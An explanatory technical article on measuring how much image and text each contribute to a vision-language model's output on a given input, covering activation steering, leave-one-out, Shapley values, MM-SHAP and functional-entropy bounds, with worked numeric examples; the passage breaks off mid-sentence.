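# Measuring how much image and text contribute to a multimodal model's output on each input, and what this says about steering

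## What it means for an image or a text to contribute to an answer

A multimodal model is a neural network that accepts more than one kind of input, or modality. The most common type, the vision-language model, takes an image and text and replies in text. For example, a traveller might photograph a bus timetable and ask when the last bus leaves. The reply may rest mainly on the image or mainly on the text, and the balance changes from one input to the next. Developers have long wanted to measure this balance because a model can score respectably while hardly using the image. Parcalabescu and Frank (2022), in *MM-SHAP*, mention models that answer "How many ...?" questions with "two" because "two" was the most frequent answer in training. A newer reason to measure it is steering, which changes a model's internal activity while it runs and can make a reply depend more on the image or more on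 the text.

### From pixels to a probability

Most vision-language models join a vision encoder to an ordinary language model through a small connecting network. The *Qwen2.5-VL Technical Report* (2025) gives the dimensions for a family of open models from Alibaba that many experiments on modality balance use. The encoder cuts the image into patches 14 pixels on a side and turns each patch into a vector, or list of numbers. The connecting network then merges each block of four neighbouring patches into one vector, called a visual token, which is the same length as the language model's word vectors (3,584 numbers in the 7-billion-parameter version). An image of 896 by 896 pixels has 4,096 patches and so becomes 1,024 visual tokens. In the successor family, Qwen3-VL, the same image becomes 784, according to *VTCBench* (2025). A short question has perhaps a dozen text tokens, each a word or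 a piece of one. Any measure that adds up effects token by token must account for this imbalance.

From here on, the language model processes image and text tokens in the same way. *A failure of Imagination* (2026) describes the patch vectors as entering the context "like the embedding of any other token". The sequence then passes through a stack of layers, 28 of them in the 7-billion-parameter model, and each layer adds something to the vector at every position. The vectors at each layer are the model's activations. The *Qwen3-VL Technical Report* (2025) describes a different design, in which visual features also enter at several layers of the language model. If an experimenter alters only the visual tokens at the bottom of that stack, image information can still enter through those layers.

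Tokens influence one another through attention. At each layer the model computes three vectors from a token's activation: a query, a key and a value. It compares the current token's query *q* with the keys *K* of the tokens before it, turns the results into weights that sum to one, and takes the weighted sum of the values *V*:

attention output = softmax(*qK*ᵀ / √*d*) *V*

Here *d* is the length of a key, and softmax turns arbitrary scores into positive numbers that sum to one. Keys determine where the model attends and values what information it takes from there. *Prefill-Time Intervention for Mitigating Hallucination in Large Vision-Language Models* (Zhang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) describes the procedure in two stages. During prefill, the model processes the whole input and stores every token's keys and values in the KV cache. During decoding, it writes the answer one token at a time,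 computing keys and values only for the newest token and reading the rest from the cache. In the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, the cache holds 28,672 numbers for each token (28 layers, four sets of keys and values per layer, 128 numbers in each key and each value) and about 29 million for the 896-pixel image.

The cache is useful for measurement because the image's entries sit at known positions, so an experimenter can add noise to those entries alone and watch the output. Separating the text's contribution is harder because a token attends only to what precedes it. *Logit Lens Supervision for Patch-Level Explanations in Vision-Language Models* (2026) describes the usual order, in which the visual tokens come before the instructions. The image's entries therefore contain no information from the question, but above the first layer the question's entries contain some information from the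 image, so adding noise to the text positions also disturbs some visual information.

To produce the next token, the model multiplies the last layer's activation at the latest position by a matrix with one row for each token in its vocabulary (151,646 in Qwen2.5-VL). This gives every token a score, and softmax turns the scores into probabilities. The model picks a token, appends it and repeats the process. Many measures of contribution start from these probabilities rather than the finished answer, because the probabilities can change a lot before the answer does.

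### Steering

Steering relies on activations being vectors that layers add to. Turner, Thiergart and colleagues (2023), in *Steering Language Models With Activation Engineering*, ran a language model on two contrasting prompts, such as "Love" and "Hate", and subtracted the second prompt's activations at one layer from the first's to get a steering vector. They multiplied this vector by a number and added it to the activations at that layer while the model processed an unrelated prompt. The method doesn't change the model's weights, so it needs no retraining. Panickssery, Gabrieli and colleagues (2023), in *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition*, averaged the difference over many pairs of prompts to cancel out anything specific to a single pair. A positive multiplier pushes the model toward the behaviour in the first prompt of each pair, and a negative one pushes it away.

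The same recipe works on the balance between image and text. Zhang, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating and Steering Modality Preferences in Multi-modal LLMs*, put each question to the model twice, once with an instruction to answer from the vision context and once with an instruction to answer from the text context. With *x*ᵗ and *x*ᵛ for the activations at the last input token under the text and the vision instruction, the steering vector toward text is the average of *x*ᵗ − *x*ᵛ over many questions, and its negative points toward the image. Parekh, Khayatan and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Steer*, compute the difference separately for each input instead. In both cases the intervention comes to

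*h* ← *h* + *αv*

where *h* is an activation at the chosen layer, *v* the steering vector and *α* the steering strength.

The value of *α* alone doesn't show how large a shift is relative to the activations. If *v* has length 10 and *α* is 2, the shift is half the size of an activation of length 40 but a twentieth of one of length 400, and activations differ in size between layers and between models. *How Far Can You Steer?* (2026) therefore reports the size of the shift divided by the typical size of the activations at that layer. Zhang and colleagues (those who steer modality preference) similarly scale the vector itself to be as long as the average activation it will be added to. Neither correction adjusts for the particular input.

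### Four questions about one photograph

Suppose a photograph shows a woman under a red umbrella, the caption beneath it reads "A woman waits for the tram under a blue umbrella", and someone asks a model what colour the umbrella is. The probabilities in the table below are invented, but you can make the same kind of table from a real model's outputs for any input.

| The model receives the question with | "red" | "blue" | anything else |
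|---|---|---|---|
| photo and caption | 0.60 | 0.35 | 0.05 |
| photo only | 0.95 | 0.01 | 0.04 |
| caption only | 0.01 | 0.96 | 0.03 |
| neither | 0.15 | 0.20 | 0.65 |

*Contribution* is how much a modality influences the output. Removing the photo lowers the probability of "red" from 0.60 to 0.01, and removing the caption raises it from 0.60 to 0.95. Both therefore contribute, even though the model's answer contradicts the caption. How much they contribute depends on the comparison. Adding the caption lowers the probability of "red" by 0.14 when the model has only the question, and by 0.35 when it also has the photo. A contribution figure is therefore meaningless without the measure that produced it, and much of the disagreement in this literature comes from measures that make different comparisons.

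How much an image or a text contributes to an answer does not depend on whether the answer is right. Parcalabescu and Frank stress this point because earlier work often estimated the importance of vision as the drop in accuracy when the image is removed. If a model uses the photo but misjudges the light and answers "orange", it is wrong with the photo and, presumably, wrong without it. The drop is zero, even though the photo produced the answer. Parcalabescu and Frank also describe a case where the model is right. Asked whether a picture of a dog matches a caption about a cat, a model correctly says no, and it says no again when the picture is replaced with a blank. Accuracy is unchanged, although the model may have used both modalities to reach its first answer.

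*Preference* is which modality the answer follows when the two disagree. Here the model says "red", so it follows the image. *Beyond Text-Dominance* (2026) defines the preference for a modality as the probability that the answer agrees with it when the two conflict. Measuring it therefore requires inputs like this one, whose image and text support different answers to the same question. Zhang and colleagues object to inferring preference from methods that remove a modality, because real inputs arrive with both present. The objection is sound for preference, but it doesn't show that such methods fail to measure contribution. The caption in the table, for example, shifts the probabilities a good deal even though the answer follows the image. If the photo were dark and blurred, the model might follow the caption simply because the photo was hard to read. *When Modalities Conflict* (2025) separates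 this effect from the model's inherent leaning, which it locates at the point where the model follows each modality equally often.

A modality is *necessary* if no one could answer without it. If the caption read "under a red umbrella", the photo would no longer be necessary, because the caption would suffice, but the model might still draw heavily on the photo. A model can also ignore an image that the question requires and guess instead. Necessity depends on the question and the information supplied with it, whereas contribution depends on how a particular model uses them. An image can be unnecessary even when no caption gives the answer away. *MMGist* (2026) names two ways this can happen: the wording of the question or its options leaves only one plausible answer, or general knowledge supplies it. In an example from *Are Multimodal Benchmarks Really Useful?* (2026), a model asked for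 the colour of a sidewalk can answer "gray" without seeing the image. But general knowledge can't tell a model what occupies a region of a picture specified only by coordinates, a case from *VisNec* (2026), a method that scores visual necessity for each sample. In practice, researchers test for necessity by withholding the image from some model, so the result depends on what that model knows.

*Vulnerability* is how easily someone can change the answer by deliberately altering one modality. The smaller the alteration to the pixels, or to the caption, needed to turn "red" into "blue", the more vulnerable the answer is through that modality. This depends on how far "red" leads "blue" and how quickly the alteration reduces that lead. A large, brightly lit umbrella may contribute more than anything else in the input and still be hard to attack because the lead is wide, while a modality with a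 modest contribution may be easy to attack when the two answers are nearly level. Vulnerability is hard to compare across modalities because there is no obvious way to equate a faint change in brightness with a replaced word.

### Why the average is not enough

Many of these quantities can be measured for each input, and researchers often average them over a dataset. Parcalabescu and Frank do so to compare models, which is a reasonable use of an average. The average is much less useful for deciding what to do with the next input. Suppose a dataset contains two inputs. For a street photo with a vague caption, the image accounts for 90 per cent of the total contribution. For a scanned letter with a typed transcript below it, the image accounts for 10 per cent. The average is 50 per cent, the same as for a model that weighs image and text equally on both inputs. An engineer who relied on that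 average and steered the model toward the text on both inputs would be pushing it further toward the text on the letter, where it already favours text. The steering strength would also have been chosen for a balanced input, which the dataset doesn't contain.

Averaging loses even more information when the measure can be positive or negative. An image can be evidence against the recorded answer, as in a *VisNec* example where the recorded answer to "Is it outdoors?" is "Yes" but the picture shows a furnished room. If the image raises the probability of the recorded answer by 0.4 on one input and lowers it by 0.4 on another, the mean effect is zero, even though the image had a large effect on both inputs.

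### Shift, resist or break

This problem has practical consequences for steering. When the vector toward text is added to the umbrella input, the answer may change to "blue", as intended, or stay "red". The output may also become empty, repetitive or meaningless, which counts as a generation failure. The input's steering response is whichever of these outcomes occurs. Engineers usually choose one steering strength for all inputs, which is a compromise. A strength high enough to change the answer on one input may cause a generation failure on another, and lowering it to prevent the failure may leave the first answer unchanged.

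It would be useful to know, before steering an input, whether steering will shift the output, have little effect or break it. Per-input contribution could be used to predict this, and *AMPS* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) already uses each modality's share of the total contribution to set the steering strength. But the definitions don't guarantee that contribution predicts the effect of steering. Adding noise to the image's cache entries tests how the output depends on stored visual information, while a steering vector moves activations at one layer in a direction taken from two instructions. The output could be sensitive to one and not the other. Testing whether they are related requires access to a model's internals, so most experiments use open models with 3 to 38 billion parameters. The largest open Qwen3-VL model has 235 billion, so results from the smaller models may not carry over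 to the strongest current systems.

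## Measuring contribution by removing parts of the input

The table for the umbrella photograph already illustrates one way to measure a modality's contribution, which is to run the model with and without that modality and compare the outputs. This method needs only output probabilities, not activations, and takes four runs for one photo and one caption. The experimenter must first choose which output to compare and what to give the model in place of the missing part. Both choices can change which modality appears to matter more.

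### Which output to explain

The coarsest option is to score the answer 1 if it is correct and 0 if it is not, as *Perceptual Score* (Gat, Schwartz and Schwing, 2021) does. This requires a known correct answer, and it detects a change in the output only when the answer switches between correct and incorrect.

The probability of one answer is more sensitive. In *Towards Balanced Active Learning for Multimodal Classification*, Shen, Huang and colleagues (2023) track the probability of the class the model ranks first on the complete input as they remove modalities. They wanted to choose which unlabelled samples people should label next, so they needed a measure that works without labels. Probabilities compress effects near 0 and 1. With two candidate answers, moving from 0.95 to 0.99 takes as large a shift in the model's logits, its scores before softmax, as moving from 0.50 to 0.84, so an effect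 on an answer the model already strongly favours looks small. *A Video Is Not Worth a Thousand Words* (2025) uses the logits instead, for all the options of a multiple-choice question at once.

Answers with many tokens raise a further problem. *Do VLMs Answer Without Looking?* (2026) explains only the first output token, which is enough when the model must reply with the letter of an option. But if the reply is "The umbrella is red", the first token is "The", and its probability has little to do with the photo. The alternative is to compute a contribution to every token of the answer and combine the results, which can be done in more than one way.

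### What stands in for the missing part

Removing a modality usually means replacing it with something else, most often zeros. Parcalabescu and Frank set the pixels of removed image patches to zero and replace removed words with a mask token, a placeholder that some language models learn to fill in during training. They zero the pixels rather than the features a vision encoder computes from them, because the features of neighbouring regions may already contain information about the removed region. *A Video Is Not Worth a Thousand Words* similarly sets video frames to zero and replaces text with whitespace.

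But a black image can itself influence the answer. If the umbrella in the photo is black, the model may well also answer "black" when given a black image and asked for the umbrella's colour, and the photo's measured contribution is then zero. Random noise doesn't suggest a colour, but it is unlike the images the model was trained on, so the output may partly reflect how the model handles strange inputs.

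Gat and colleagues replace the missing image or text with one from another sample, drawn at random. Each part then looks natural on its own, and there is no setting to tune. But the wrong image or question can mislead the model as well as deprive it of the right one. When LXMERT, an early vision-language model, is tested on VQAv2, a large set of questions about photographs, its accuracy falls from 69.0 per cent to 27.4 per cent if another sample's question replaces the real one. Always giving the most common answer would score 31.4 per cent. On counting questions, LXMERT scores 14.6 per cent with another sample's image, against 19.0 per cent for the most common answer. Some of the drop in accuracy therefore comes from the replacement misleading the model.

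Hu, Li and Zhou (2022), in *SHAPE*, found that the loss of accuracy also depends on whether the replacement input comes from an example with the same label. Their models labelled illustrated tweets as positive, negative or neutral. One model lost 65 per cent of its accuracy when each tweet's text was replaced with text from a random tweet. The loss was zero, within the error, when the new text came from a tweet with the same label, and 97 per cent when it came from a tweet with a different label. With three equally common labels, a third of random replacements have the same label and do no harm, so the average loss should be two thirds of 97 per cent, or about 65 per cent. A dataset with ten labels would give a higher figure for a model that used the text in the same way.

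*Do VLMs Answer Without Looking?* hides tokens by blocking attention to them, which avoids adding invented content to the prompt. It also keeps the answer instruction and chat formatting visible in every run, because a model without them may fail for reasons unrelated to the question.

The choice of stand-in changes the measured contributions for LXMERT. Parcalabescu and Frank report that its accuracy on visual questions falls to 31 per cent when they delete the image and to 8 per cent when they delete the text, so the text looks 23 points more important. In Gat and colleagues' figures, which use borrowed inputs, the text is only 9 points ahead. None of these stand-ins is neutral, and a contribution figure is hard to interpret unless its author names the one used. A measurement on a single input is worth repeating with a second stand-in to check whether the ranking changes.

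### Leave-one-out and the Shapley value

Write *v*(both), *v*(image), *v*(text) and *v*(neither) for the chosen output in the four runs. The question itself stays in place throughout, and "text" means the passage or caption that comes with it. *Leave-one-out* takes the complete input and removes one modality:

leave-one-out for the image = *v*(both) − *v*(text)

leave-one-out for the text = *v*(both) − *v*(image)

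The perceptual score of Gat and colleagues applies leave-one-out to correctness. Each sample's score starts at 1 if the model is right on the intact input and 0 if it is wrong. They then subtract the fraction of inputs on which the model is right after one modality is replaced with another sample's. They draw five replacements per sample, so each sample's score is a multiple of 0.2, and it cannot be above zero if the model gets the intact input wrong. Averages over a dataset are more informative. Gat and colleagues divide these averages by the gap between perfect accuracy and the accuracy of always giving the most common answer to compare tasks, or by the model's own accuracy to compare models.

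Gat and colleagues used this score to find a failure on VQA-CP, a version of the visual question dataset in which answer frequencies differ between training and test. The best model they tested answered yes/no questions with 83.1 per cent accuracy, and with 82.5 per cent when it received random images. They looked at the samples with low image scores and suspected that the method's extra training examples had merely shifted the balance of "yes" and "no" answers. When they trained an older model on the same examples, with the images and questions unaltered, its overall accuracy came within 0.4 points of the best model's.

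Leave-one-out can't distinguish whether a model ignores part of its input or uses it but can find the same facts elsewhere once it is removed, because the measured contribution is zero in both cases. In the same paper's results on dialogues about a picture, removing the picture's caption left one model's ranking score unchanged at 69.00. Gat and colleagues conclude that the models seem to ignore the caption and that it is probably redundant, but these are different explanations, and the unchanged score is consistent with both.

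The *Shapley value* deals with this by also asking what a modality adds when the other is absent. Lloyd Shapley proposed it in 1953 as a fair way to divide the winnings of a cooperative game. Let the players join one at a time, record how much each arrival changes the total, and average over all the orders in which they could arrive. With two modalities there are two orders, so the image's value is

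*φ*(image) = ½ [*v*(image) − *v*(neither)] + ½ [*v*(both) − *v*(text)]

and the text's value follows by exchanging the two. For *p* players in general,

*φ*ⱼ = Σ [ |*S*|! (*p* − |*S*| − 1)! / *p*! ] · [*v*(*S* ∪ {*j*}) − *v*(*S*)]

where the sum runs over every set *S* of players that excludes *j*, and the fraction is the probability that exactly the members of *S* arrive before *j* in a random order.

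Hu and colleagues explain that this is the only rule with four properties. The values add up to *v*(everything) − *v*(nothing). Players that make the same difference to every group receive the same value. A player that never changes anything receives zero. If the output is the sum of two other outputs, each player's value is the sum of its values for those two. The first property makes the choice of *v*(nothing) important, because it affects the total to be divided. Hu and colleagues distrust an input made entirely of zeros, because the model's prediction on it depends on arbitrary details of training such as the initial weights. They use the most common class instead. On a set of opinion clips, always guessing "positive" is right 71 per cent of the time, so a model that reaches 80 per cent has only nine percentage points to divide between speech and transcript, even if it relies heavily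 on both.

Three invented inputs show what the two measures capture. The output is the probability the model assigns to the answer it gives when it has both the image and the text.

| | Input A | Input B | Input C |
|---|---|---|---|
| neither | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| image only | 0.60 | 0.90 | 0.10 |
| text only | 0.30 | 0.90 | 0.10 |
| both | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| leave-one-out, image / text | 0.60 / 0.30 | 0 / 0 | 0.80 / 0.80 |
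| Shapley value, image / text | 0.55 / 0.25 | 0.40 / 0.40 | 0.40 / 0.40 |

For input A, the image contributes 0.50 when added first and 0.60 when added second, an average of 0.55. The text contributes 0.20 when added first and 0.30 when added second, an average of 0.25. These averages sum to 0.80, the full difference between 0.10 and 0.90, whereas the leave-one-out values sum to 0.90 because they count part of the effect twice. The two measures give similar results on an input like this.

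Input B could be a scanned letter with an accurate transcript. Either the image or the text is enough, so whichever is added first contributes 0.80 and the other contributes nothing. Averaged over the two orders, each gets 0.40. Input C could be a map whose legend is in the text, where neither is useful alone. The first one added then contributes nothing and the second contributes 0.80, so each again gets 0.40. The Shapley values are identical, although input B needs only one modality and input C needs both. If the image became unreadable, the model could still answer input B from the text, but it could not answer input C.

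The algebra explains why. Subtracting one Shapley value from the other leaves *v*(image) − *v*(text), and adding them gives *v*(both) − *v*(neither). Four runs produce four numbers, but the pair of Shapley values retains only these two combinations. What it loses is the interaction,

*v*(both) − *v*(image) − *v*(text) + *v*(neither)

which is 0.10 for input A, −0.80 for B and +0.80 for C. Each leave-one-out figure equals the Shapley value plus half the interaction, so reporting both measures recovers the missing information at no extra cost.

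Hu and colleagues use this expression, computed from accuracy over a dataset, as a cooperation score. The score was about 1 for the illustrated tweets, because nearly all the accuracy came from the text. It was 42.5 for a task in which the model judged whether one sentence implies another, with the two sentences treated as the two modalities. *Lluna* (2026) applies the idea across examples with more than two modalities, computing exact Shapley values over every subset and an interaction for each pair. A negative interaction means that two modalities have less effect together than the sum of their separate effects, as in input B. Information theory has its own measures for the two extremes, which it calls redundancy and synergy.

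Choosing a different answer to explain can also reverse the ranking of photo and caption. In the umbrella table, the Shapley values for the probability of "red" are 0.695 for the photo and −0.245 for the caption. For the probability of "blue", calculated from the same four runs on the same input, they are −0.40 and 0.55. The photo accounts for 74 per cent of the total absolute value for "red" and 42 per cent for "blue".

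### From modalities to tokens

MM-SHAP, Parcalabescu and Frank's method, treats each piece of the input as a player and groups the pieces by modality only at the end. Treating each modality as one player wouldn't show which part of the photo or caption contributed to the output.

The text is already split into tokens. The method divides the image into square patches, using more and smaller patches for longer texts so that the text and image have about the same number of pieces. Most images in the original experiments had 16 patches. Markers that only separate the parts of the sequence or summarise it are automatically assigned a contribution of zero.

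The method next forms coalitions, which are subsets of pieces that stay visible while masks cover the rest. It treats image and text pieces alike, so one coalition might be the word "umbrella" and three patches of pavement. Forty pieces can form about a trillion coalitions (2⁴⁰). The method samples 2*p* + 1 of them for *p* pieces, which is 81 here, and uses the outputs to estimate a Shapley value *φ*ⱼ for every piece. The value is positive if the piece raises the output and negative if it lowers it.

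Finally, the method drops the signs, adds up the values within each modality and divides by the total:

text share = Σ_text |*φ*ⱼ| / (Σ_text |*φ*ⱼ| + Σ_image |*φ*ⱼ|)

The image share is the remainder. Parcalabescu and Frank call the two shares T-SHAP and V-SHAP.

The method uses absolute values because it is meant to measure whether a piece of the input is active, whichever way it pushes the output. Suppose one image patch has a value of +0.3, another has −0.3, and the only word that matters has +0.2. The patches cancel, so the net effect of the image is zero, but their absolute values add up to 0.6 out of a total of 0.8, which makes the image share 75 per cent. That share fairly describes how much processing the image is involved in, but it would be misleading as a measure of how far the image moved the answer.

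Dropping signs also counts sampling error as contribution. If 36 patches have no effect but sampling gives each an error of about 0.01 in either direction, the signed errors nearly cancel, while their sizes add up to about 0.36. This upward bias pulls every share toward 50 per cent when the two modalities have equally many pieces, and averaging over a dataset doesn't remove it. Parcalabescu and Frank argue that sampling fluctuations average out, but that holds only for errors that go in both directions. For single inputs they suggest drawing more coalitions, and they used ten times as many for their worked examples. *Uncertainty-Aware Multimodal Learning via Conformal Shapley Intervals* (2026) puts intervals around Shapley values instead of reporting single numbers.

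Parcalabescu and Frank built the method because a model can use the image without this showing in its accuracy, as in their example with the dog picture and the cat caption. They add that the drop in accuracy often reflects the task more than the model. LXMERT does far worse without the question than without the image, but so would anyone, because even without the image, a question like "How many ...?" shows that the answer is a number. Accuracy also depends on a threshold, so a model gets the same credit whether it scores the fit between picture and sentence at 0.51 or 0.99, though it may have reached those scores in quite different ways.

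Their results support the claim that accuracy and contribution are separate. On VALSE, a benchmark of captions and slightly altered wrong captions, the correlation between accuracy and text share was about 0.02 for most models and tasks. When a counting test was changed to penalise a bias toward small numbers, LXMERT's accuracy fell from 69.2 to 42.6 per cent, but its text share fell only from 47.3 to 46.4 per cent. Parcalabescu and Frank count this stability in the method's favour. It does show that MM-SHAP doesn't simply track accuracy, but the measure could also be stable because it is insensitive, and the pull toward 50 per cent would make it less sensitive. No one knows the true share for these inputs, so the experiment can't show which explanation is right.

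The 2022 results are now mainly of historical interest because the models scored images against sentences or chose from fixed answers, and did not write text. CLIP, which processes image and text separately and compares them at the end, had an average text share of 50.7 per cent on VALSE. LXMERT relied more on the image (41.9 per cent text), and four versions of ALBEF relied more on the text (56 to 62 per cent). Earlier studies had disagreed about whether such models favour text or vision, and MM-SHAP suggested that it depends on the model. Text shares also depended on the input, varying between samples with a standard deviation of about 12 points, and LXMERT's average rose from 35.5 to 62.8 per cent when random captions replaced the matching ones.

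### Models that write their answers

Parcalabescu and Frank (2024), in *Do Vision & Language Decoders use Images and Text equally?*, extended the method to models that generate text. Each output token has its own set of Shapley values, one for each input piece. They divide each value by the sum of the absolute values in its set, so that a token with a large probability doesn't dominate. They then average each piece's signed ratios over the output tokens, take the absolute value of each average, and add these up by modality.

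The order of these steps matters. When averaging comes first, a patch with a ratio of +0.4 for one output word and −0.4 for the next averages to zero and is not counted. *Investigating Modality Contribution in Audio LLMs for Music* (2025) drops the signs first and then sums over all the output tokens, so if a sound has opposite effects on two words, both effects count. Both papers call the result a Shapley share of the modalities, but their figures for long answers are not comparable.

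Parcalabescu and Frank tested four open models with 7 billion parameters each. The table gives the text share, in per cent, on 100 visual questions.

| Model | Answer | Explanation after the answer | Reasoning before the answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| BakLLaVA | 87 | 63 | 61 |
| LLaVA-NeXT-Mistral | 97 | 69 | 71 |
| LLaVA-NeXT-Vicuna | 89 | 84 | 83 |
| mPLUG-Owl3 | 85 | 83 | 83 |

All four models rely mostly on text for their answers, and they use the image more in their explanations than in their answers. The difference is large for two of them but only two points for mPLUG-Owl3, the newest. Parcalabescu and Frank report that the image contributes even more when a model reasons before answering than when it explains afterwards. Their averages on VALSE support this, as BakLLaVA's text share falls from 88 per cent for answers to 71 for later explanations and 64 for prior reasoning. On these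 visual questions, however, the two kinds of explanation hardly differ.

Some of the 85 to 97 per cent text share may reflect the models' need for instructions, so it doesn't establish that they barely use the image. The text pieces include the prompt, which in the multiple-choice tests ends with "The correct answer is: (". Masking that opening bracket may make the correct letter improbable, whatever the image shows. This would also explain part of the difference between answers and explanations, because the prompt's format constrains a one-letter answer more than a free-text sentence. *Do VLMs Answer Without Looking?* reduces the problem by never masking the instruction. It also averages the values within each modality instead of adding them, so a modality can't gain simply by having more tokens. Comparing text shares with and without the instruction among the players would show how much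 of the text's lead comes from the instruction. The models tested are also small and date from 2023 and 2024, so the figures shouldn't be applied to the strongest current ones.

The method is also slow. Comparing the contributions to an answer and its explanation took about 25 minutes per example for the LLaVA-NeXT models on a data-centre graphics card, which is why most of the experiments used 100 samples. At that speed, an engineer couldn't use the method to set a steering strength for each incoming request.

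### Valuing modalities with correct labels

Going back to whole modalities as players makes the calculation cheap again. Wei, Feng and colleagues (2023), in *Enhancing Multimodal Cooperation via Sample-level Modality Valuation*, did so in order to train better models. Their output is

*v*(*S*) = the number of modalities in *S* if the model is right when it receives only those, and 0 otherwise

with zeros in place of missing inputs. If the model is right with two modalities, the Shapley values sum to 2, and a value below 1 marks a modality that contributes less than its fair share. Suppose the model gets input A right from the image alone but not from the text alone. The image then scores 1.5 and the text 0.5. Inputs B and C both score 1 and 1, so this version can't tell redundancy from mutual dependence either. In fact (1, 1), (1.5, 0.5) and (0.5, 1.5) are the only results possible on a correctly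 answered input with two modalities.

The valuation is coarse, but Wei and colleagues used it to improve training. They repeated samples with the stronger modality blanked out, and did so more often when the weaker modality had scored lower. Accuracy at recognising actions from sound and video rose from 62.3 to 66.9 per cent. Repeating the stronger modality instead lowered accuracy to 59.0 per cent, so the benefit didn't come from repetition alone. They also built a dataset in which sound and vision contribute about equally on average but unequally within samples. Three existing methods that correct only for the average imbalance did slightly worse on this dataset than no correction (82.9 to 83.1 per cent against 83.2), while the per-sample method reached 84.7. These last gains are small, and the networks were small classifiers, not vision-language models. Still, this is one of the few experiments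 that test a per-sample contribution measure by acting on it.

The formula needs the correct answer for every sample, which is available for training data but not for incoming requests. Shen and colleagues remove this requirement by using the probability of the model's own top answer instead of correctness in the same two-modality Shapley formula. They then convert the sizes of the two values into shares. These shares describe how much each modality contributed to the model's answer, whether or not it was correct, which is also what someone needs to know to steer that answer.

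### Does a Shapley share reveal preference?

Zhang and colleagues' objection to inferring preference from removal extends to Shapley values, on the ground that every modality is indispensable in real tasks. For example, if the question counts as the text, a model can only guess the answer to "What colour is the umbrella?" without the photo, and it has no task without the question. This is the pattern of input C, and it gives image and text equal Shapley values for any model that can do the task. A model that follows every caption that contradicts the photo would therefore get the same equal split as a model that follows none. The objection is right, because the split describes the task rather than the model's preference.

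Keeping the question fixed and treating the photo and the caption as the players is better, but it doesn't fully answer the objection. The difference between their Shapley values is *v*(image) − *v*(text), and both terms come from runs in which the model had only one of the two inputs. Suppose the umbrella model, given photo and caption together, assigned 0.60 to "blue" and 0.35 to "red", instead of the 0.35 and 0.60 in the table. Its top answer would then match the caption instead of the photo. But the photo's Shapley value for "red" would only fall from 0.695 to 0.57, and the caption's from −0.245 to −0.37. The difference would still be 0.94, and the photo would still have the larger share, 61 per cent.

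This matters most on carefully made conflict inputs. Zhang and colleagues kept only samples that are readable from either the image or the text, and every model they tested scored above 95 per cent when given just one of the two. On such inputs, *v*(image) will be high and *v*(text) low for the answer the image supports in nearly every model, so the Shapley difference will hardly vary across models, even though their preferences vary a great deal. Among the conflicts where a model followed either the image or the text, LLaVA-1.5-7B followed the image in 13.4 per cent, while Qwen2.5-VL-7B did so in 56.3 per cent of a smaller sample.

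Explaining the model's own answer, rather than a fixed one, restores some of the connection between the Shapley values and the model's preference. In the altered umbrella example, the answer is "blue", the caption's value is 0.675 and the photo's is −0.275. The signs match the preference, but the answer alone already showed it. The Shapley values also estimate how strongly the photo counted against the answer, which can differ between two inputs with the same answer.

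Removal and conflict inputs therefore work better together. *Beyond Modality Preference* (2026) describes MMCD, a test set that pairs pictures of simple coloured shapes with captions that contradict them. If a model follows the caption on such a pair, running it on the picture alone shows whether it can recognise the shape and colour.

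## Measuring contribution by noise and gradients

Removing a photo changes the input drastically, and the result depends on what replaces it. A gentler test is to keep both modalities in the input, disturb one and measure how much the output changes. Gradients make this efficient. They measure how fast the output changes with each number in the input or in the model's activations, and a single backward pass through the network computes them all. Huang and colleagues combine noise and gradients in the modality contribution ratio (MCR), which gives the image's and the text's shares of the total contribution for one input. The ratio is derived from a quantity called functional entropy.

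### Functional entropy

Let *z* be a noisy copy of an input, drawn from a Gaussian (bell-shaped) distribution centred on the real one, and let *f*(*z*) be a function that is never negative. The functional entropy of *f* is

Ent(*f*) = E[*f* log *f*] − E[*f*] log E[*f*]

where E is the average over the noise. It is zero if *f* has the same value for every noisy copy, and positive otherwise. For example, if *f* is 0.5 for half the copies and 1.5 for the other half, the functional entropy is 0.131. When *f* varies only a little, functional entropy is roughly its variance divided by twice its mean, so it measures spread. It differs from the more familiar Shannon entropy, which measures how uncertain an outcome is.

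A year before the perceptual score, Gat, Schwartz and colleagues (2020), in *Removing Bias in Multi-modal Classifiers*, applied functional entropy to multimodal models. For *f* they chose the cross-entropy between the model's output on the noisy copy and its output on the original. For two distributions *P* and *Q* over the possible answers,

CE(*P*, *Q*) = −Σ *P*(*y*) log *Q*(*y*)

If noise in the photo shifts the answer probabilities by different amounts from one copy to the next, *f* varies and its functional entropy is high. The entropy is zero when the photo has no effect on those probabilities, because *f* is then constant.

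Functional entropy can be estimated directly by drawing noisy copies and replacing both averages with sample averages. This estimate is too low on average, because the function *t* log *t* curves upward and random error in the sample average therefore inflates the term being subtracted. With one copy the two terms are identical, so the estimate is always zero. With three copies, the example above gives 0.088 on average, two thirds of the true value. Gat and colleagues avoid direct estimation because the subtracted term contains the logarithm of an average. They also tested it in training on SocialIQ, a set of questions about social situations in videos. Maximising the direct estimate gave 63.9 per cent accuracy, the same as ordinary training, while using the bound described next gave 67.9 per cent.

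### A bound that needs only gradients

The log-Sobolev inequality, a result from functional analysis, puts an upper limit on functional entropy. For Gaussian noise with variance 1 in every coordinate,

Ent(*f*) ≤ ½ E[ ‖∇*f*‖² / *f* ]

where ∇*f* is the gradient of *f* at the noisy copy and ‖∇*f*‖ is its length. The average on the right is the *functional Fisher information*. If *f* is steep around the real input, noise can spread its values widely, and if *f* is flat, it can't. This expression contains no logarithm of an average, so a sample average estimates it without bias, even from one draw.

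*A Functional Information Perspective on Model Interpretation* (Gat, Calderon and colleagues, 2022) shows that the limit equals the functional entropy for *f* = *e*ˣ. For other functions, the limit can be far above it. If image and text had equal functional entropies but limits of 1 and 3, the image's share calculated from the limits would be 25 per cent instead of 50.

To get a figure for each modality, Gat and colleagues use a property called tensorization. If the noise in the image is independent of the noise in the text, then

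Ent(*f*) ≤ E[Ent_image(*f*)] + E[Ent_text(*f*)]

Here Ent_image varies the image noise while holding the text noise fixed, and E then averages over the text noise. The 2020 paper simplifies this by adding noise to only one modality in each term. The log-Sobolev inequality bounds each term separately.

The simplified version misses interactions between the modalities. If *f* changes only in proportion to the image's disturbance multiplied by the text's, the inequality counts the joint effect twice, once under each modality. The simplified version leaves it out because one of the two disturbances is always zero, which makes their product zero. A similar problem arises with a scanned letter and an accurate transcript. Noise in either copy has little effect as long as the model can read the other, so both scores are low. Dividing them by their sum hides this, because the resulting shares look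 like those of any other input.

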